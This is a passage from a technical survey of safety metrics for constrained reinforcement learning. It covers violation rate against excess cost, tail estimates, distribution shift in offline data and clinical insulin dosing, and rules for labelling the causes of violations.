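With one hazard, 90% of the robot's episodes were safe and rewarding, but the policy still exceeded the tail budget. A larger multiplier might have closed that gap, but the experiment kept the multiplier fixed. With two hazards, the policy had the lowest violation rate in the table but a higher CVaR than with one or four. Its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce that CVaR.

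### Fewer violations, larger violations

One method can also be safer than another by violation rate but less safe by excess cost. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent is a transformer whose weights are fixed after training, but it can still improve at an unfamiliar task by using the history of its earlier episodes, which it receives as input.

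Each test had its own budget, which makes the average cost particularly uninformative. If an agent has a cost of 30 under a budget of 40 and a cost of 10 under a budget of 5, its average cost is below the average budget, but it exceeded its budget in half the tests.

The experiments compared a network called Safe AD with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier during use. A-Lag changes the probability of each action a according to its predicted immediate cost ĉ(a):

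new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ ĉ(a))

The multiplier λ starts at zero, and A-Lag updates it after each episode. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, setting λ = 2 lowers the probability of the costly action from 50% to 12%. The comparison also included CDT, an offline method that takes a target reward and a remaining budget as inputs.

| Robot | Method | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
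|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 0.356 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 0.184 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant | CDT | 0.364 | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 0.123 | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 0.158 | 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 0.239 | 85 | 20.2 |

On Ant, A-Lag broke its budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so their excess cost was the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag broke the budget more often than Safe AD but by less. CDT and Safe AD had almost the same violation rate on Ant, but CDT's excess cost was about 18 times higher.

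A-Lag's multiplier contributed to the larger overshoots on Ant. Turning it on, rather than holding λ at zero, reduced the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but increased the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. Preventing only small violations would have raised the average overshoot but lowered the total excess, so some of the remaining violations must have become larger, or new large ones must have appeared. Kwon and colleagues note that A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so an action with delayed costs can look safe, but they do not attribute the larger violations to this.

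A method can also have a low violation rate because it doesn't attempt the task. In a grid world with a hidden goal, CDT exceeded its budget in 10.8% of episodes, the lowest rate of the three methods, but it almost never found the goal.

### How long a violation lasts

All the measures so far start from an episode's total cost, so they ignore the order of its steps. A robot that clips 20 hazards for one step each has the same total as one that sits in a hazard for 20 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are more harmful and also teach the agent less about where the safe boundary is. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which works as follows:

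1. Choose a part of the training run, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
4. Keep only the worst batches, 10% of them in the main results.
5. Average the values that remain.

In a 1,000-step episode, the robot that sits in a hazard scores 0.02 and the one that clips hazards scores 0.001. Dividing by episode length matters when episodes can end early. A walking robot that falls after 20 steps cannot exceed a budget of 25, but if every step was unsafe, its score would be 1.

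On one test task, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's final policy had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had an average cost of 0.01. WCSAC thus had longer violations while learning but ended with a much safer policy.

A policy can have a low EMCC and still exceed its cost limit. On three of the tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area, which took about 9 steps of a 50-step episode. Its EMCC settled at 0.18 to 0.22, the lowest or joint lowest of the five algorithms late in training, while its cost stayed above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

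Batch size also complicates the comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the algorithms that reuse stored experience collected one. Even with the same policy, the maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode. If 5% of episodes score 0.8 and the rest 0.1, batches of one give an EMCC of about 0.45 and batches of 20 give 0.8. CPO's larger batches tend to raise its EMCC, so the finding that it scored lower than WCSAC is convincing. On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.58 late in training and SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.21, but batch size could account for part of that difference.

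### Overspending on the way to a safe policy

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe exploration should aim for a low total cost over training and few episodes with a very high cost, as well as a compliant final policy. The paper measures total cost with the cost rate and very costly episodes with high percentiles of episode cost. A percentile is simpler than CVaR but doesn't reflect how high the costs above it are. If 96 episodes out of 100 cost 10 and four cost 1,000, the 95th percentile is 10, while CVaR_0.1, the mean cost of the worst 10 episodes, is 406.

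The cost rate, as its proposers acknowledged, can hide high costs early in training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark suite that runs on graphics processors, use a measure without this weakness. Cumulative violation is the average of

max(0, J_C − d) / d

over the whole training run. Suppose a policy averages 40 per episode for the first half of training and 10 for the second, with a limit of 25. Its average over the run is exactly 25, so its cost rate is compliant. Its cumulative violation is 0.3, because it was over the limit by 60% for half of the time. The measure still uses the average cost at each point, however, so a policy that stayed lopsided throughout training would score zero.

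Tomilin and colleagues compared cumulative violation with reward efficiency, the area under the reward curve, scaled by the best final reward on each task. A high reward efficiency means the method learned early. They trained four methods on eight tasks with ten seeds each. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must obey a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot over training was larger than the entire budget.

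All the methods met the limit on Humanoid Velocity by the end of training, so a table of final results would show no difference in safety. FOCOPS was the only one that never exceeded the limit during training, but it barely learned the task. Wherever the PID version or the plain multiplier violated the limit, the PID version violated it less, as expected if it reduces multiplier lag.

OmniSafe's case study described P3O as conservative compared with PPO-Lagrangian because a smaller share of P3O's training episodes exceeded the limit. The two findings are compatible if P3O exceeds the limit less often but by a larger amount, as A-Lag did on Ant. Differences in tasks and settings could explain the discrepancy just as well.

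### Choosing a measure for the constraint

The form of the constraint determines which measure decides whether a policy has failed.

| Constraint | Deciding measure | What else to report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most d | Mean episode cost | CVaR or excess cost |
| Every episode within d | Violation rate, which must be zero | Excess cost |
| Chance of exceeding d at most δ | Violation rate, compared with δ | Excess cost |
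| Chance of entering a hazard at most δ | Share of episodes with any contact | Length of contact |
| No contact at any step | Number of contact steps | Longest run of contact steps |
| Mean of the worst tenth at most d | CVaR_0.1 | Reward |

For the rule that every episode must stay within budget, Wachi and colleagues define the quantity to control as the violation rate, the probability that an episode exceeds the budget. How much the size of the excess matters depends on the kind of harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The violation rate captures nearly all that matters in this case, since a car that is slightly short of energy is stranded just like one that is very short. If the cost were a dose of radiation, the size of the excess would matter a great deal.

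The safety measure used in training can differ from the one used in evaluation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a limit on expected cost can enforce a limit δ on the chance of entering an unsafe state. In an episode with T + 1 states, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total is the number of unsafe states minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below δ, and by Boole's inequality the chance of entering one is also at most δ.

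With discounting, the policy can exceed δ by a small amount that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A robot that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and stays for 100 steps satisfies a chance limit of 0.05 but fails the condition, because its expected number of unsafe states per episode is 1. Evaluators should therefore directly count the episodes in which the robot enters a hazard.

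### Tail estimates from few episodes

CVaR_0.1 uses only a tenth of the recorded episodes, so estimating it takes many more episodes than estimating the mean. Suppose a robot has a cost of 5 in 99% of episodes, and in the other 1% it gets stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps, for a cost of 1,000. Its true mean is about 15, within the limit, and its true CVaR_0.1 is 104.5. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no stuck episode, in which case the estimated CVaR_0.1 would be 5 and the robot would pass as tail-safe. With one stuck episode the estimate is 104.5, and with two it is 204.

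A measured violation rate of zero is uncertain for the same reason. If a policy breaks its budget in 3% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes will have no violations about 5% of the time.

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) shows that estimating CVaR to within a small error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. This result assumes that extreme values are rare enough, which estimating a percentile doesn't require. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) relies on a similar rate, with the gap between the observed and true distributions shrinking as 1/√n for n samples. For distributions with heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) uses an estimator that truncates extreme values. If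 the cost per step is at most 1, the total cost of a 1,000-step episode cannot exceed 1,000, so the tail is bounded, but the bound is 40 times the usual limit.

Evaluating one policy over more episodes also doesn't show what another training run would produce. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds and measured the uncertainty in their final rewards and costs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

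Most of Tetteh and Fleming's results use three seeds and ten tail episodes per seed. Large differences, such as 0 against 597 on HalfCheetah, would probably hold with more seeds and episodes, but small ones might not. A single Walker2d run kept OQ-SAC from being tail-safe on every seed. Its CVaR_0.1 was 28.3, and it would have passed if one episode had cost 33 less.

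## Distribution shift in recorded data and in deployment

More test episodes give a better estimate of a policy's cost, but only under the test conditions. The filter on the robot with worn tyres would have passed any number of tests on new tyres. Distribution shift has different causes. A policy that learns from recorded data may choose actions that the data doesn't contain, even though nothing in the world has changed. A policy trained in a simulator may run on a machine that differs from the simulated one, or face a different mix of cases. Conditions may also change while the policy is running.

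### Actions missing from the records

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway, as a case for offline learning. Crews cannot practise near-collisions there, but ships' transponders produce a huge record of positions, speeds and headings. This record shows the results of the actions crews took, but gives little evidence of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

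A cost critic gives an estimate even for actions missing from the recorded data, because a neural network returns a number for any input. Training pulls the estimate towards the observed cost only for recorded actions. For other actions, the estimate depends on how the network generalises and can be too high or too low. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, it favours those whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic's errors therefore matter more than they would if the policy chose actions at random.

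Suppose ten unrecorded actions all have a true future cost of 30, against a limit of 25. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost, or about 14.6. The policy picks the action with that estimate and exceeds the limit by 5. With 100 actions to choose from, the lowest estimate would be about 5. The critic is unbiased in both cases, and the error comes entirely from choosing the minimum. An agent that could act in the environment would try the action, observe a cost of 30 and correct the critic, but an offline agent can't do this before deployment.

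The error can also spread to earlier states. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use a hazard critic, which predicts the worst violation that lies ahead under the safest available behaviour. They set h(s) to 25 for a state with a cost and −1 for a state without one, and count a state as feasible if its hazard value is zero or less. If action a leads from state s to state s′, the standard update is

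Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′))

where V_h(s′) is the lowest hazard value of any action in s′. Suppose that every recorded action in s′ leads into a hazard and has a value of 20, but the network guesses −0.5 for one unrecorded action. The minimum is then −0.5, and s′ counts as feasible. With γ = 0.99 and no cost in s, the action that leads to s′ gets a value of −0.505 and looks safe as well. Without the wrong guess, its value would have been 19.79.

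Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, avoids taking a minimum over all actions by fitting V_h only to the recorded ones. Its loss penalises V_h more for being above an action's value than for being below it, so V_h settles near the value of the safest recorded action. For example, if the two penalties have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the data contain two equally common actions with values of −1 and 25, V_h settles at 1.6. The critic would then classify the state as infeasible although the data include a safe action. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, V_h would be −0.74, and the critic would correctly classify the state as feasible. The method can thus be too cautious, but it does not classify a state as feasible unless the data include a safe action there.

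Like the feasibility gating that Tetteh and Fleming tried, FOCAL then trains for reward in feasible states and for lower hazard in infeasible ones. In both kinds of state, it penalises actions that are far from the recorded action. Many earlier methods instead copy recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage and τ is a constant. Overestimating the advantage by 3τ multiplies the weight by about 20, so a few errors can dominate an update. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of such updates depends exponentially on the advantage error, whereas for FOCAL it grows linearly with the variance of the critic's error.

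FOCAL still depends heavily on the hazard critic, which determines which objective applies in each state, how widely the policy samples actions, and which sampled actions it may execute. If the critic wrongly labels a state as feasible, all three steps can fail together.

### Scoring offline methods on DSRL

Researchers often test offline methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of recorded data for simulated tasks. They train each policy on a fixed dataset, run it in the simulator and divide its average cost by the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if this normalised cost is at most 1.

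*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 DSRL tasks and averages each score over three cost limits, three seeds and 20 test episodes. Averaging over limits can hide a failure. Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 whatever the limit. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. Because this average is below 1, the policy counts as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by half and does not adapt to the limit.

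Su and colleagues wanted to improve on models like CDT, which take a remaining budget as an input. In training, the budget label at each step of a recorded trajectory is the cost incurred over the rest of that trajectory. In deployment, the operator sets the first label to the cost limit, say 25. If few recorded trajectories have a total cost near 25, the model has few examples to imitate, even if the dataset contains thousands of lower-cost trajectories that also satisfy the limit.

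Their method, Boundary-to-Region, discards every trajectory whose cost exceeds the limit and relabels the rest:

new label at step t = old label at step t + (d − C)

where C is the total cost of the trajectory. A trajectory that cost 10 now starts with a label of 25, and once it has incurred a cost of 6, its label is 19 instead of 4. The recorded states and actions stay the same. The model therefore learns to associate a budget of 25 with all the safe behaviour in the data, much of which stays well below the limit.

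The method copies recorded actions instead of searching for ones with a low predicted cost, so it doesn't exploit a critic's errors in the way described above. It can still drift into unfamiliar states. Its safety proof assumes that errors in the model's implicit cost predictions add up to less than a safety margin over the episode. With a margin of 5 and 1,000 steps, the average error must be below 0.005 per step. Su and colleagues acknowledge that states far outside the data can break this assumption.

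Boundary-to-Region met the safety standard on 35 of the 38 tasks. Two of the other three were CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, in which a wheeled robot earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs a cost for crossing boundaries that cut across it. None of the eight methods compared was safe on either task. The table gives results for four of the methods, with normalised reward first and normalised cost second.

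| Method | CarCircle1 | CarCircle2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all recorded trajectories | 0.72, 4.39 | 0.76, 6.44 |
| Copy only safe trajectories | 0.37, 1.38 | 0.54, 3.38 |
| CDT | 0.60, 1.73 | 0.66, 2.53 |
| Boundary-to-Region | 0.51, 2.14 | 0.42, 1.90 |

A likely reason is that high reward comes with high cost in these datasets. A policy that copied every drive had the highest reward in the table and a cost more than four times the limit, so the typical recorded drive earns high reward but is unsafe. A policy that copied only the safe drives still exceeded the limit, perhaps because few safe drives remained or because small copying errors carried the robot over a boundary. On CarCircle1, Boundary-to-Region had a higher cost than copying only the safe drives, so the relabelling did not help safety there.

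Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL satisfied the limits on every DSRL task they evaluated. If others can reproduce this result, the circle tasks can be learned from the data, though they are difficult for these methods. Passing DSRL shows only that a method handles the gap between the data and the learned policy, because the simulator used for testing follows the same rules as the one that produced the data.

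### Which component changed

Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distribution shift" for a change in the process that generates the data, so they would not apply it to the offline gap. If a learned policy visits states that are rare in its dataset, the cause is learning, and the environment has not changed. Similarly, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce different observations without any shift. Replacing the rule with random moves would be a shift. The working definition here is broader and includes the offline gap, so readers of a failure record labeled only "distribution shift" cannot tell whether to improve the training data or inspect the machine.

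To identify what changed, Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states. Wibowo and colleagues changed each part separately in a simulated grid, where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles.

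| Component | Change in the grid | Possible change for the Point robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom | Layouts contain more hazards |
| Observation | Agent's view moves one cell off centre in both directions | A sensor loses its calibration |
| Policy implementation | Software rounds the network's outputs | Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip |
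| Transition dynamics | Obstacles start to move | Tyres wear down |
| Reward | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and reaching the target earns 1 instead of 10 | Operator changes the value of a goal |

This list omits the cost function because the taxonomy starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. A taxonomy for safe reinforcement learning needs it as a sixth entry, since the cost function in a CMDP can change too. For example, if a new safety rule widens each hazard by 10 cm, the same drive incurs a higher cost even though the five listed components stay the same.

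In the grid experiments, three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, trained for 400 episodes, and a change was introduced after episode 250. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered best and PPO's performance suffered most. When the view moved off centre, success fell sharply for DQN and A2C but only slightly for PPO.

Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in published results for trained policies. On simulated tasks with a robot hand, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under the hardest change of colours and 81% under the hardest change of camera view. The method SGQN lost about 64% and 43% under the same changes. Whether either method is "robust to distribution shift" therefore depends on which component the tester chose.

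These experiments measured reward and success, which do not show whether a robot became less safe or only less capable. Testing for a shift in safety requires measuring cost before and after each component changes.

Observations alone may not reveal that anything has changed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera shows a mirror image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases. A monitor that compared only these first readings would not detect that both the starting probabilities and the camera had changed. The agent's mirrored movements could reveal the problem once it acted.

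### The same policy with a different mix of cases

The simplest shift to calculate is a change in how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 16 on common layouts and 56 on rare ones, with a limit of 25. If p is the share of rare layouts, the expected cost is

16(1 − p) + 56p = 16 + 40p

When 10% of layouts are rare, the policy's cost is 20, which is within the limit of 25. When 50% are rare, the cost is 36, although only the distribution of starting states has changed. The policy exceeds the limit when rare layouts make up more than 22.5% of the total.

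If a developer reports the average cost separately for each of the two kinds of layout, an operator can calculate the expected cost for any mix, which a single average does not allow. The separate averages also show that the policy was already far over the limit on rare layouts when its overall cost was 20.

The calculation relies on the cost within each group staying the same. It would fail if the new site had layouts unlike either group, or if the robot responded differently to its controls.

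### Training on one patient and treating nine others

New patients present this harder problem because the same dose can affect each of them differently. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and a patient model accepts or rejects them. The agent observes glucose readings, the amount of insulin still active and recent meals, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs it.

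The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. That gives nine conditions for each algorithm and 72 settings in all. In every setting, the policy was trained on one patient and then treated nine others without further learning.

The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The study also used a risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose, because low glucose is the more acute danger. Both are clinical measures, not the cost used in training, so they do not directly show whether a policy exceeded its limit d. Kwon and colleagues checked that higher cost went with higher risk.

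| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
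| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |

The two algorithms not mentioned earlier are CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, and RCPO, which subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the training standard. Seven algorithms met both on the training patient, but none of them met either on unseen patients. Five lost more than 10 percentage points of time in range. CPO lost 10.6 points, or about two and a half hours a day.

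PCPO is the exception. It improved slightly on unseen patients, but this does not indicate robustness because PCPO had not learned an adequate treatment. The other seven methods differed from one another by less than 4 points on unseen patients, so the choice among them mattered less than the change of patients.

Training on one patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, but the performance of a policy trained on many simulated patients might have dropped less. Evaluation episodes also lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, so errors that build up over a week could explain part of the drop in performance. The results do not separate the effect of longer episodes from that of training on one patient.

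### Filtering actions for an unseen patient

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter without retraining the policies. For each of the policy's leading proposals, the filter predicts the patient's glucose for up to two hours, and it lowers the probability of proposals that look dangerous. Its prediction model learns a set of typical glucose responses and finds the combination that best fits the patient's recent data. This lets the filter adapt to a new patient while the policy stays fixed.

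The table shows the change in time in range from filtering, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

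The paper's headline gains of 13–14% for strong algorithms come from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over the three types, these two algorithms gained 7.8 and 8.9 points, which is still a large improvement for a component that needs no change to the policy. The paper also reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved. The average for all eight is 4.5 points.

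Time in range does not capture every effect of the filter. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the filter made glucose more variable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, even though it increased time in range for all three. Larger swings in glucose are themselves a clinical risk. A simpler filter with fixed rules often performed worse than no filter. It corrected high glucose with large doses, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which started the cycle again.

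The predictive filter also needs a reasonable policy. It adjusts the probabilities of the policy's own proposals, so it cannot do much if most of them are bad. With PCPO, the fixed rules could do better because they override the policy.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low glucose for a filter that penalises actions it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit. If the filter overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 over the prediction period with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee does not cover penalised actions, which the policy can still choose with a lower probability. The filter also switches off its predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors had made it overreact.

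The value of α also has to hold for the patient being treated. It might not if the patient's body responds in a way the model has not learned, just as the original policies failed on new patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and they tested the system only in simulation.

### Conditions that change during operation

A policy may also encounter new conditions partway through a run. If it is still learning, it may be unsafe for a short time and then recover, and an average over the whole run can almost hide this period.

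Suppose a car drives for 10,000 steps and traffic conditions change ten times. It commits violations on 20 of the 50 steps after each change and on no other steps, so its overall violation rate is 200/10,000, or 2%. A second car also has a rate of 2%, but its violations are spread evenly. The first car needs to adapt faster or drive more cautiously after a change, while the second has a fault unrelated to the changes.

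A measure aligned to the moment of change separates them. If changes occur at times t_1 to t_K, and v_t is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, the violation rate in the W steps after a change is

(1 / KW) × the sum of v_t over the W steps after each t_k

With W = 50, the rate is 40% for the first car and about 2% for the second. At W = 500, the first car's rate falls to 4%, so a report needs to give the window length. It should also give the rate in a similar window before each change. Otherwise, a policy that commits violations on 40% of all steps would look like one whose violation rate rises to 40% only after a change.

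The grid experiments of Wibowo and colleagues show how much a whole-run average can dilute an effect. DQN's average success rate over 400 episodes was 0.687 without a change and 0.479 when the agent's view moved off centre, a difference of about 21 percentage points. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the whole difference arose in the last 150, where the gap averaged about 55 points.

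Wibowo and colleagues propose reporting the immediate effect of a change separately from the recovery. The immediate effect is the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. Other measures record the lowest performance, the time needed to reach a chosen target and the performance at the end of the window. They then combine several of these into one adaptation score:

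score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − E)]

All performance values lie between 0 and 1. F combines the averages before and after the change, E is performance at the end, T is the recovery time, H is the length of the window, and G is the gain from the lowest point to the end.

This score is a poor summary of safety. Suppose two runs have F = 0.6 and E = 0.8, and neither reaches the recovery target, so T = H. The first run falls to 0.2 at its worst and the second to 0, so their gains are 0.6 and 0.8 and their scores are about 0.64 and 0.67. The second run scores higher despite falling further, because the score increases with the size of the rebound. If the scale measured freedom from collisions, the lowest point would matter more than the rebound and should have its own column.

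An agent might also prepare for a change before it happens. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes comparing how much conditions are about to change with how much change the agent can handle. A network summarises current conditions as a set of numbers and forecasts them a short time ahead. The distance between the two sets, A, measures the coming change. The agent's capacity, C, comes from earlier changes after which its violations fell to a tolerated rate within a fixed time. If A is greater than C, the method lowers the amount of predicted risk that it allows:

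allowed risk = τ_0 − λ max(0, A/C − 1)

For example, with τ_0 = 0.4, λ = 0.2, A = 3 and C = 2, the allowed risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A filter then replaces actions whose risk exceeds that level. The method can also penalise risky actions during learning.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness changed, with ten random seeds. The main benefit was fewer violations shortly after the traffic changed. The learning penalty reduced these early violations further, while filtering was the more cautious way to limit the worst risks.

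However, the simulated traffic changed with probability 0.5 at every step, so each set of conditions lasted only two steps on average. With a five-step window, about 97% of all steps would fall within the window after a change, and the aligned rate would nearly equal the rate for the whole run. Longer stable periods would make it easier to tell whether the method helps the car recover after a change or makes it more cautious all the time.

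## Assigning a cause to a violation

Suppose ten trained policies for the Point robot exceed their cost limit, and an engineer wants to know why. The logs contain thousands of hazard contacts. A slow multiplier, a faulty filter or an inaccurate cost critic could have caused any of them. The engineer needs a procedure that a colleague could repeat on the same logs with nearly the same result.

### Choosing what to label

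A label can apply to a step, an episode or a training run, depending partly on the form of the constraint. Failure mechanisms also act over different timescales. A safety filter fails to find a safe action at a particular step, while a Lagrange multiplier that adapts slowly has its effect over many updates.

The unit of counting also affects which fault looks most common. If one of ten policies enters hazards on 40,000 steps and the other nine on 1,000 each, about 82% of those steps come from a single training run. Counting by step would make that run's fault look like the method's main weakness.

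Even a single event may not have a clear beginning. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an annotator marked an interval for each failure of a simulated robot arm, from the earliest frame where the failure may have begun to a frame by which it had certainly occurred, usually half a second to two seconds later. *AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses failures of language-model agents, picks a single step instead. It checks a set of rules at every step and stores each breach with its evidence. A language model then chooses the first step whose evidence is enough to explain the failure. For collisions like the delivery vehicle's, the log has to start well before the contact.

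### What to record

Each mechanism leaves different traces, and the engineer can look for them only if the software saved the relevant numbers.

| Suspected cause | What to record | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| CPO update has no solution | Feasibility of each update | A series of recovery steps while cost is over the limit |
| Filter has no safe action | Solver status, proposed and executed actions | No solution shortly before a contact |
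| Filter's model is wrong | Predicted and actual next states | Contact after an action that the filter approved |
| Multiplier reacts late | λ and average cost at each update | λ still rising while cost is already falling |
| Cost critic is too optimistic | Estimated and realised future cost | Estimates well below what follows |
| Policy is in unfamiliar conditions | Distance from the training data | Larger distances before violations than elsewhere |

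These records should also cover uneventful steps. The fact that a robot is far from its training data before 60% of its contacts is little evidence of a cause if it is equally far from the data on 60% of all steps.

Some convenient measures can mislead. For offline learning, Bista suggests the average distance from a proposed action to the five nearest recorded actions, which ignores the state. The data may include many examples of driving at full speed on open floor and none near hazards, yet full speed would get a low distance in both places. Measuring the distance between state–action pairs avoids this problem. Bista also divides the projection residual by the size of the proposed action. Changing a drive setting from 1.0 to 0.2 then scores 0.8, while changing it from 0.01 to −0.2 scores 21, although the second correction is much smaller. Keeping the undivided residual as well is safer.

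### Writing the rules first

The engineer should write the rule for each label before looking at the results. One rule might be to label a contact "no safe action" if the filter failed to find a solution at least once in the previous 20 steps. With a window of 200 steps, more contacts would get the label, and an engineer who already suspected the filter might be tempted to choose the longer window.

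Results from *FailPoint-X* show how much such a choice can matter. Li, Yan and colleagues compared a policy trained only on human corrections with one also trained on the original demonstrations. From ordinary starting positions, the second policy's success rate was 2.3 percentage points higher under the time limit they had fixed beforehand, and 13.5 points higher under a limit of 1,200 steps, which they adopted after seeing some of the results.

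The rules should allow several labels for one violation. Suppose 60 out of 100 violations match the rule for a late multiplier, 30 match the rule for an optimistic critic, and 25 match both. Then 65 violations have at least one label, and the other 35 are unexplained. The report should give all these numbers, because a reader who saw only 60 and 30 might conclude that 10 were unexplained.

A count of causes has to include unexplained cases, because dropping them inflates the share of every cause that is easy to recognise. Leaving out unclear cases is sensible for a benchmark that needs clear examples, such as *FailPoint-X*, whose team withheld 55 candidate failures, 19 of them because the annotator was uncertain. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, uses a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures whose cause it cannot isolate. One reason is that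 blaming the model for a broken tool would teach the model to work around the tool.

### Agreement between labellers

If two people apply the same rules to the same logs, their labels should mostly match. The percentage of matches overstates their agreement, because they would sometimes choose the same label by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two engineers each give every violation one main label:

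| Label | First engineer | Second engineer | Both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late multiplier | 50% | 60% | 30% |
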